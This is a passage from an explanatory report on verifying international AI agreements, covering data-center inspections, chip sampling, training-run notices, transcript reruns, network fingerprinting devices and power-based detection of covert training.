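This could happen, but it depends on whether new software improves the detection of cheating faster than it improves spying. Satellites improved both, and the superpowers still agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. But they could hardly have stopped the satellites anyway, whereas a host can switch off a meter.

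Daley's remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, because a promise that inspectors will ignore whatever they don't need is not enough. The host should be able to check what the system collected, what the verifier kept and who saw it. Before anyone uses the system, experts would test how much it leaks when someone asks it many questions or combines its answers with other information.

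The INF Treaty's instant photographs let the host control what inspectors recorded, because the host took the pictures and got a copy of each one. The Soviets were concerned about CargoScan's magnetic tape, which holds more than a print and is easier to copy. Modern data is even easier to copy. Filtering what inspectors collect also can't stop a rival from combining the agreed system's reports with what its spies and satellites have found. Daley describes one recent study that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a determined state.

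### Managed access at a data center

Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare large training runs, and a host has declared a hall with 30,000 chips. Six inspectors come to check whether these are the chips the host declared and whether the hall is using about as much power as the declared work would need.

The host meets the inspectors at one door, takes their phones and leads them along a marked route. Sheets cover the racks to hide how the chips are connected. The inspectors draw 40 rack numbers from a bag. At each one, an escort lifts the sheet far enough to show the chips' labels and photographs the labels, and both sides receive a print. The inspectors then go to a meter room, where a sealed device compares the hall's power use with the declaration and displays either "consistent" or "not consistent".

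Most of this has a precedent, but each practice still reveals something:

| Practice | Precedent | What inspectors could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the racks | Shrouds in chemical inspections | The size of the hall, the type of cooling and how closely the racks stand |
| Keeping to a fixed route | The IAEA's strategic points | Who works there, and which doors the host avoids |
| Using a joint instrument | Agreed procedures for CargoScan | When the work starts and stops, if the device reveals its readings |
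| Giving a yes-or-no answer | Limits on chemical analysis | A little more with every new question |

The joint meter would be the hardest part to agree on. The host would worry that a meter brought by the inspectors contained a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors would worry that one supplied by the host always displayed "consistent", whatever it measured. The two sides could build several identical meters together, choose one at random to install, and each take another apart to check it. Each side could then put its own seal on the installed meter, so that neither could open it without the other noticing.

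The number of yes-or-no answers would also need a strict limit. One answer about power use reveals very little, but if inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, they could halve the possible range with each question. Ten questions would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The two sides should agree on the questions before the visit and count answers from earlier visits toward the limit.

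They would also need a plan for a finding of "not consistent". At Votkinsk, the disputed railcar could stand in a building for eight days at little cost. Stopping 30,000 chips for eight days would cost about $11.5 million, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. It would be cheaper to let the work continue while the host kept its records in a sealed store on its own premises, under two locks, until experts had settled the dispute. The IAEA does something similar when it studies sensitive drawings without taking them away.

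### Secrets that fit in a pocket

The main problem with the nuclear comparison is that uranium and missiles are physical objects, while a trained AI model is a file. If a thief takes 10 kilograms of plutonium, the plant's accounts may show the loss. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the IAEA's equation would show nothing missing, however many copies were taken.

A model file is also easy to move. A model of a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send it anywhere in under half an hour, and inspectors at a data center's gate would not see it leave. Watching the gates at Votkinsk was useful because a missile could hardly leave any other way, and the INF protocol even barred aircraft from landing inside the fence except in emergencies.

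Nuclear secrets can leak as information too. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took uranium centrifuge designs from the Netherlands that helped Pakistan build a bomb. But Pakistan still needed years, special materials and factories to build the centrifuges and enrich uranium. Someone who steals a finished model can use it the same day, given enough chips to run it. A short description of a better training method could also be valuable, and a visiting engineer might be able to memorize it.

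Copying and deleting also create problems for the verifier. A host with 108 hours to prepare for a challenge inspection would have time to transfer a forbidden model abroad about 200 times and could then erase the original. Deleted computer records may leave very little evidence, whereas chemical weapons tend to leave traces in the soil and on equipment, and Syria's old program left tens of thousands of pages of paper. Some of the chemical inspectors' rules would also make no sense in a data center. For example, a host can log off the computers at a chemical plant because inspectors are there to look at the chemicals, but inspectors at a data center need to find out what the computers are doing.

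Negotiators would also have to keep updating the rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. A sheet that hides everything important about current racks might leave the most valuable secret of a later design visible.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the theft of models, data and code as the main threat to confidentiality. This suggests that a host should worry less about what visitors see than about what they connect to its machines. A power meter with no link to the computer network can't leak the model. A device that reads the data passing between chips could give the verifier much more information about the training run, but it might also leak the model if someone tampered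 with it.

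## What could a visitor see and count at a large data center?

Inspectors can check a good deal by reading, walking and counting, without connecting anything to the host's machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe this kind of low-technology inspection in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. They think countries could start most of the basic steps within a year, because these need cameras, guards and clipboards but no new kind of chip. The main difficulty is getting the host's permission.

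Suppose a host has declared a site with 100,000 AI chips, and six visitors are coming for three days.

### The declaration and the building

Weeks before the visit, the host sends a declaration listing the buildings, the power supply and the chips with their serial numbers. The declaration must define what counts as a chip. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and *Methodology*, from the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, warns that the names cause confusion. A declaration of "100,000 GB200s" could mean 100,000 processors or 200,000.

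Visitors first compare the building with its plans, much as IAEA inspectors check the design of a nuclear plant. They start outside, where the cooling equipment usually stands around the building or on the roof because modern AI data centers give off so much heat. Backup generators tend to stand in a row alongside, with a substation nearby. Inside, the visitors follow the power lines and cooling pipes to see whether any lead to a room that isn't on the plans. If everything matches, the building could hold roughly what the host declared and probably has no undeclared hall.

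A diplomat could do some of this alone, such as counting fans, but it takes an engineer to say what the fans are for. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### Counting the chips

Six people can't check 100,000 chips in three days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the serial numbers of a random sample. With 72 chips to a rack, the site has about 1,400 racks. If 5 percent of them differ from the declaration, visitors who open 60 racks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent differ, which is still about 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 46 percent, and visitors would have to open about 270 racks to bring it back to 95 percent.

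The visitors should draw two samples. They can catch a host that has exaggerated its capacity by picking serial numbers from the host's list and looking for those chips. To catch a host that is hiding capacity, they have to pick racks from the floor and check whether the chips in them are on the list. A nervous rival will care more about hidden capacity, which an inspection that only works through the host's list would never find.

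A diplomat can read the serial number on a chip, but it takes a specialist to tell whether the label belongs to that chip or whether someone has modified the chip.

### Cables and power

A hall built for training has very fast links between its racks because the chips must keep sharing their corrections to the model. An engineer, unlike a diplomat, can trace the cables and switches and judge how many chips could work on one job. But the same hall can also answer customers' requests, so even the engineer can't tell from the network alone whether the hall is being used for training.

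Scher and Thiergart suggest using the cables to restrict training. The host would divide its chips into pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion numbers. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. Answering text requests takes about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. As an illustration, they propose a limit of 125 kilobytes a second. The pod could still answer text requests, but a single exchange of training corrections would take 75 days.

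Loading the model into the chips would take 75 days too, so the pods would need a switch that restores the fast link periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position. The limit might also rule out generating images or video, and negotiators would have to keep revising it as researchers find ways to train with less communication. The limit would suit a site that the host says is only for inference, but not one where the host has just announced a large training run, because training needs the fast links.

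Power use offers a rough check on the chip count. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, need about 130 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads would add 20 to 40 percent on Epoch AI's usual assumptions, so the whole site should draw between 156 and 182 megawatts at full load. If the meter showed 250 megawatts, the host would need to explain the difference. But the 26-megawatt range in the estimate is enough to run about 15,000 more chips, and it widens if the hall mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers. A diplomat could copy down the reading but would need an electrical engineer to determine whether the meter covers every line into the building.

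### Cameras and conversations

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says countries could use physical inspection now, but that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could therefore leave cameras behind, in tamper-indicating cases like those the IAEA uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest pointing them at the chips to show that nobody adds, removes or rewires any. Joint guards or cameras at the doors would make it harder to carry chips out. They also suggest that an AI model both sides trust could review the footage.

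The cameras reveal almost nothing about what the chips are calculating, though they can show that the chips are off. Scher and Thiergart point out that a host could prove this by taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table.

A diplomat is most useful in interviews. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding them in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The visitors could separately ask a technician, an electrician and a shift manager when the hall last ran at full power, and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues call interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well people involved in a violation can lie. The people who replace broken chips may not know what the chips are computing, and the researchers who do know may work in another city, so the visitors should ask to meet those researchers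 too.

### How many inspectors?

Scher and Thiergart count the hiring of inspectors as a cost but don't estimate how many a treaty would need. A reasonable team might consist of a chip specialist, a network engineer, an electrical engineer, a camera technician, an interpreter and a diplomat. If each member spends five working days on a visit, including travel and writing the report, the visit takes 30 person-days. Visiting the world's 50 largest AI data centers four times a year would then take 6,000 person-days, the work of about 30 full-time inspectors.

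Scher and Thiergart think verifiers would probably have to cover far more than 50 sites. They cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts of capacity, many of which have no AI chips. Covering all of them at the same rate would take about 300 inspectors. Governments can afford that many, but they would need to recruit enough engineers.

### From chips to capacity

Once the visitors trust the chip count, they can calculate how much work the site could do. If each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, the site can perform:

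100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days. The site could complete twelve such runs in a year, or none.

The answer also depends on how the host trains. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but nearly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Using them would cut the time from 29 days to about 15, although the visitors would count the same number of chips. If training used only 20 percent of the chips' capacity, the time would double.

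The bigger problem is that a visitor could estimate the data center's capacity but not see what it was being used for. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper notes that most chips that run AI models can also train them. The racks would look the same whether they were training a model, answering customers' questions or analyzing reconnaissance photographs for an air force.

Visitors would learn little about a data center's purpose by counting its chips. According to TechNode (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan say DeepSeek will use them for inference and has no current plans to use them for training. Visitors could confirm the number of chips, but they would have to rely on the company's word about how it uses them.

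Visitors also cannot assume that the chips are busy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the number of chips China owns from the work its AI systems do. Assuming that 20 percent of the stock is working at any moment, it arrived at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. The estimate would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent, and ChinaTalk considers that whole range plausible.

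### What outsiders already know about two sites

A rival can learn the rough size of a site it knows about without being invited in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough. In early 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI counted the cooling equipment in a satellite image and found enough to support only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By June, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 946 megawatts, so Musk's announcement was several months early.

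Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) give estimates for that site and for one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. The power figures cover the computing equipment but not cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives the ranges in the second row. The last row assumes that one user has the whole site and that training uses 40 percent of its capacity.

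| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power supply | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Likely range | 680 to 1,320 MW | 120 to 240 MW |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Maximum 8-bit operations a second | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | 32 hours | 18 days |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2.

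Satellite images can also show roughly when a building starts operating. In March 2026, one building at Horinger had cooling towers with no vapor above them, and a crane still stood over the building. By May, cars were parked outside and the images showed the blur of moving fans. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating.

A visit would add more at Horinger than at Colossus 2. Epoch AI had to infer Horinger's chips from its cooling equipment and Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI checked its power estimate against the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. It also assumed that about 76 percent of the rack space was in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district. Satellites can't show how full the racks are, but visitors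 could find out in an afternoon. If every rack were full, the estimate of the site's computing capacity would rise by about a third.

A stock-market filing has already disclosed many of the chip numbers and much of the power use at Colossus 2, but who does what there is still an open question. Epoch AI lists three users, which are SpaceXAI (the site's owner), the AI company Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. Visitors could ask how the three divide the chips, and might see separate halls or locked cages, but they couldn't confirm from the hardware what each was running. They could also easily miss a training run, because a user with the whole site to itself could complete 10^26 operations in less than half of a three-day visit.

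### A notice for a training run

A notice for a training run could copy the pattern of the Vienna Document's notices for large exercises:

| Entry | Example | Could a visit check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Hall 2 of a named campus, with coordinates and a floor plan | Yes |
| Dates | 1 March to 5 April | Only that the hall was busy during the visit |
| Chips | 100,000 of a named model, with serial numbers | Yes, by sampling |
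| Planned compute | 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers | Only that the chips could do this much in the time |
| Purpose | A general-purpose language model for commercial use | No, though interviews might turn up contradictions |
| Other users | Two companies renting Hall 3 | Partly, from contracts and staff |
| Contact point | A named office that answers day and night | Yes, by calling it |

Visitors can check some entries against each other even when they can't check them directly. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips can perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in these 35 days, so a plan for 10^26 is believable. If the host had declared 10^25 for the same chips and dates, the run would need only three days, and a rival could reasonably ask how the chips would be used for the other 32.

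The dates are probably the most sensitive entry. A host worried about provoking a race could give only the month the run will end, though this would make the notice less useful for planning a visit.

Governments would also have to decide which training runs must be announced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules, under which runs above 10^22 operations would need official approval and runs above 10^24 would be banned. Those thresholds are meant to stop the most advanced AI development, and a duty to announce runs could start far higher. But a threshold of 10^26 would miss some important models. The paper cites an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

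They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years. A fixed threshold would soon stop covering the kind of model it was written for, so the parties would have to review it every year. They would also need a rule for when several related runs count as one, because hosts in Europe have reported large military exercises as several small ones.

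## Can instruments show what the chips are computing?

Counting the 100,000 chips at a declared site doesn't show what they are computing. To find that out, visitors would need records of the computation and a way to catch a host that falsifies them. Researchers have proposed collecting this evidence from the chips' memory, the network cables and the power supply.

### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that many later proposals build on. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split its numbers, called weights, among many chips. Each chip's share changes at every step of training, so a copy taken at a random moment is evidence of what the chip was training and how far the training had got.

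The scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly stops the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. The host stores this snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
2. The host also keeps a transcript of the run, made up of the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model from various stages. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
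3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes stored on them and look for signs of tampering.
4. The host loads the transcript into a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster reruns parts of the training and reports whether they lead to the snapshots, and whether the run obeyed the rules.

A hash is a digital fingerprint, like the one that could identify a drone's software after an exercise. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find a second file that gives the same string.

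By handing over a hash, the host commits to a file without revealing it. If the host reveals the file later, the verifier can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the file was accurate to begin with, so the scheme also needs random snapshots and reruns.

Large training runs would be fairly easy to catch this way. In Shavit's example, a host with 100,000 H100 chips carries out a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Spread over a year, the run would occupy at least 4,030 of the chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 4,030 will have taken at least one in the past month. A chip picked at random from the host's 100,000 then has about a 3.8 percent chance of revealing the run, so inspectors who check 60 chips a year have a 90 percent chance of catching it. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model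 of 2020, could fit on 10 chips, and inspectors would have to check 24,300 chips a year for the same chance of catching it.

The scheme also works only if the host can't secretly stop the chips from taking snapshots, and many older chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit found no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the host let the verifier monitor.

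### Why training is hard to rerun

Rerunning a whole training run would settle most questions about it, but it would cost as much as the original. The host would also have to put its most valuable data and methods on the trusted cluster. Even then, the result wouldn't match exactly, because tiny differences in how the hardware calculates make otherwise identical runs diverge. A host might also fabricate a transcript that ends in the right weights.

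Shavit's partial solution comes from a method called Proof of Learning. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, reruns the steps between them, and accepts the transcript if the result is close enough to the second checkpoint. This tolerance has to allow for the drift, which gives a dishonest host some room to falsify the transcript. Researchers have already fooled the original version of the method, and Shavit's scheme would have to withstand a stronger attacker, because the host knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than it spent on training.

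*OVIG* (2026) describes a system of this kind. It divides a run of *N* steps into *N*/*s* segments of *s* steps, and the host commits to the state of the model at the end of each segment. Other machines can then rerun any segment from its saved starting point. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations takes 100,000 steps and the host commits to a checkpoint every 10 steps. Rerunning 300 of the 10,000 segments would repeat 3 percent of the work, or 3 × 10^24 operations. That would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips nearly three months, at the speeds assumed for the 100,000-chip site. Shorter segments would take less computation to rerun, but the host would have to store more checkpoints, and each can take up terabytes.

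Inference is easier to audit than training, where every step builds on all the previous ones. An auditor who has the finished model, the customer's question and the settings can rerun a single answer without rerunning any earlier ones. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that many systems already give results that are identical down to the last bit if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same. They add that DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model with little apparent loss of speed. When the results should match exactly, the auditor doesn't have to decide how large a difference to accept.

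Some newer training methods make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so much of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way. One of Shavit's main ideas for making false transcripts harder to produce was to have the host commit to the training data in advance, which it can't do for data generated during the run.

### Six layers of evidence

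In their 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the host do the computing it declared? Did that computing obey the rules? Did the declared sites do anything else? And are there large sites that the host didn't declare? They then describe six "layers" of evidence, each of which is meant to help with all four questions:

| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
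|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip ran | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Evidence of the data passing between chips | Engineers still have to design, build and vet suitable taps |
| Physical sensors | Power readings to compare with the declared work | The analysis has unsolved technical problems and probably needs a trusted cluster |
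| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

If one layer fails, another may still catch the violation. But the six layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors may both rely on a trusted cluster to analyze what they record, so a flaw in the cluster could undermine both. Whistleblower programs and interviews both fail if the only people who know about a secret run are determined to keep it secret.

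Baker and colleagues give no date by which the whole system could be ready. They think governments could start using the staff-based layers with relatively little preparation. A determined host could probably get around the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes adding dedicated verification hardware to data centers and building a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. The hardware would produce commitments to the code and data used at each monitored site. The host would later reveal the originals inside the neutral data center, where the verifier could run secret tests on them, and only the results would leave.

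Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install verification hardware outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months of focused work, but that new features inside chips would take several years. They judge that rules on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could be within a few years if governments make a serious effort. These estimates already assume that governments will use AI for secret work and that companies will learn to split training among small sites.

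They are much less hopeful about rules on AI-enabled weapons, whose verifiability they rate as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work, partly because armed forces won't open such systems to detailed checks. Instruments are therefore more likely to help observers at a training run than at a drone exercise.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues have designed one version of this hardware, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. It would sit where a data center's network meets the outside world and hash everything that passes through, so no one could send out a stolen or secretly trained model over the network without leaving a record.

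Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the device, as with a jointly installed power meter. Cankaya and colleagues address this by letting each side watch the components it doesn't trust, rather than by trying to build a processor that both trust.

They do this with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber into two beams carrying the same signal. A splitter has no processor and runs no software. When the device sends hashes to the verifier, a splitter gives the host an identical copy of the signal. The host can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else was sent. Splitters elsewhere in the device let the verifier check the components that the host controls.

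Traffic would go through several stages:

1. The device removes features of the traffic, apart from its actual content, that could carry a hidden message.
2. It calculates a hash for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The host stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The host sends the matching data to a sealed facility, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the declared work. The verifier learns whether the records pass but never sees the data.

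The first stage needs random numbers that neither side can choose. To produce them, each side picks a number and commits to it with a hash, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.

The device would record only what enters and leaves a data center, so a host could still run a secret computation on its chips, though it would struggle to get a large result out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for the network inside the building, which would record the computation more directly. They assume that inspectors have made sure no other cable or transmitter connects the site to the outside, so using the device would require the same guards, cameras and floor plans as an ordinary inspection.

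Even the monitored cables would not be completely secure. In a worst-case estimate, a host running a cluster of 200,000 chips could still smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would remove most of this risk, because the auditor could then treat any difference between the recorded answer and the rerun as suspicious.

### What 300 clean checks would prove

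An auditor who can't rerun everything has to decide how many records to check. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor picks *n* records at random. Each record picked is true with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the auditor has found nothing wrong, *p* could still be above zero, but a large *p* would have required a lot of luck. To be 95 percent confident, the auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

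(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 checks find no false records, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the records are false. If 3,000 checks find none, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. In a similar example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching a host that has falsified 0.1 percent of its records. The total number of records hardly matters, so a site with a billion records needs no more checks than one with a million.

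This works only if the auditor chooses records at random, after the host has committed to them. A host that could predict the choice would make sure those records were honest.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it does so only half the time, 300 clean checks limit *p* only to about 2 percent. This matters more for training than for inference because an inexact rerun is more likely to miss a false record.

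Finally, the result covers only the traffic that the host has declared and the device has recorded, not anything at an undeclared site.

Even 1 percent can be a lot of computing. The site with 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If every record stands for the same amount of work, 1 percent of the records represents 1.3 × 10^25 operations, about three times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. To lower the limit to 10^24 operations, the auditor would need about 3,800 clean checks a year. Negotiators should therefore start with the smallest training run they want to catch and calculate the number of checks from that.

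### Training's rhythm in the power supply

A power meter needs much less cooperation from the host. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips pause about once a second to exchange results, and the site's power use drops by around 30 percent during each exchange. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because customers send requests at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software that looks for this rhythm in a meter's readings. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or a network link slows down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a drifting signal. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent of training when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. If the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the new method caught at least 96 percent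 at every level of drift they tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

The meter doesn't have to be very sophisticated, but many ordinary ones would be too slow. It has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to about a third.

These figures are for five-minute periods. A day has 288 of them, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day. Against the strongest concealment they tested, the method caught at least 87 percent of training runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. A verifier that started a new test every day at each of the world's 50 largest sites would still get about 18 false alarms a year.

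All of this evidence comes from simulated power data. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to build their own model of inference and haven't compared it with a real site. The software also detects a regular rhythm whatever causes it, so a company processing a large batch of documents in regular rounds could set off the alarm, as could a chip's own power-management system.

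Like a limit on network speed, the method would be most useful where the host has promised to do only inference. At an announced training run, the meter wouldn't show which model the host was training.

A power meter is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, measured the energy that different kinds of arithmetic use on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The most energy-intensive operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least, so the same amount of electricity could power very different amounts of computing. Even after the verifier had confirmed the declared work, the power reading alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity.

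The limit fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest additional restrictions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. This is a large improvement, but if the same percentage applied to the site with 100,000 chips, hidden work could in principle reach 10^26 operations in about 200 days. The 5.9 percent figure is a cautious upper bound, and a real host might not be able to hide that much.

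### Measuring a real chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reported measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped around one of the chip's power cables recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip trained a model, ran inference or sat idle.

Kimpson's software learned only from examples of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and doing nothing) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. Run continuously for a day, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

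At that false-alarm rate, inspectors at a large data center with a probe on each of 100,000 chips would get more than 270,000 false alarms a day, which is far too many. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because the 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of generating text. The model was also tiny by current standards, at 168 million weights, and Kimpson didn't test one probe on several chips at once.

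An alarm also doesn't mean that the chip was training a model, because the software reacted just as strongly to other undeclared work, such as ordinary scientific calculations. The software would suit an agreement that requires the host to declare everything the chips do. It would be less suitable for a busy commercial data center, where the host would have to provide a sample recording of every kind of work.

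The sample recordings are the weakest part of the method. When they came from a single day, the software flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days. If a dishonest host corrupts the recordings, the software can miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made and then test the software with known examples of training. Visiting inspectors could do both, and would learn more from this than from walking past the racks.

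Gargiulo and Kulp had already measured the current drawn by real chips in 2026. According to Kimpson, software they trained on labeled examples could tell AI training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy. It was less reliable when the operator disguised the training in ways the software hadn't learned.

### Chips that record their own work

A power meter measures computing from outside the chip, but a chip with suitable security features could itself keep a signed record of which program it ran, on what data and for how long. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification layer.

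These records could provide information that a meter can't. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), they could help show how a model is built and whether its developers used reinforcement learning. They might also show that the developers trained it to follow a particular set of written principles. A rival worried about the purpose of a training run would find this much more useful than the number of chips. But nobody has yet worked out how to extract this information without also exposing the company's secrets.

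Some of the necessary features already exist. "Confidential computing" lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, so two parties can combine secret data without seeing each other's. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled hackers could break the current versions.

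Counting operations on the chip would be a more direct way to check the size of a training run. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls them weak against a dishonest host because Nvidia designed them for debugging. The paper describes two stronger designs. One would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each keeping track of how much computing the owner was still allowed to do. Together they would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. The other would put a separate guard processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and pass all instructions and data through it. The case would be easier to protect, but breaking into it would defeat the whole system.

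Even a perfect counter would take many years to become common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers, or five and a half to eight years in total. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic about Shavit's snapshots, which they think chips could log within one to five years.

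The bigger obstacle may be trust, because American officials would have to trust records produced by a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials those produced by an Nvidia chip. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Verification hardware outside the chip is easier to trust because it can use older and simpler components, which the two sides could manufacture together.

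### What has been built

The instruments are at very different stages:

| Instrument | What people have built or measured | What still needs doing |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and rerunning | Research methods for rerunning segments of training | A method that can withstand a government trying to fool it |
| Network fingerprinting | A software simulation of the device | A hardware demonstration and attacks by independent testers |
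| Power meter for a whole site | A detector tested on simulated data | Measurements at a real site with many chips |
| Current probe | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | Tests on larger models and many chips at once |
| Confidential computing | Features on existing chips and a pilot project | Protection against government hackers |
| Operation counters on chips | Counters for debugging | Counters that the owner can't alter |

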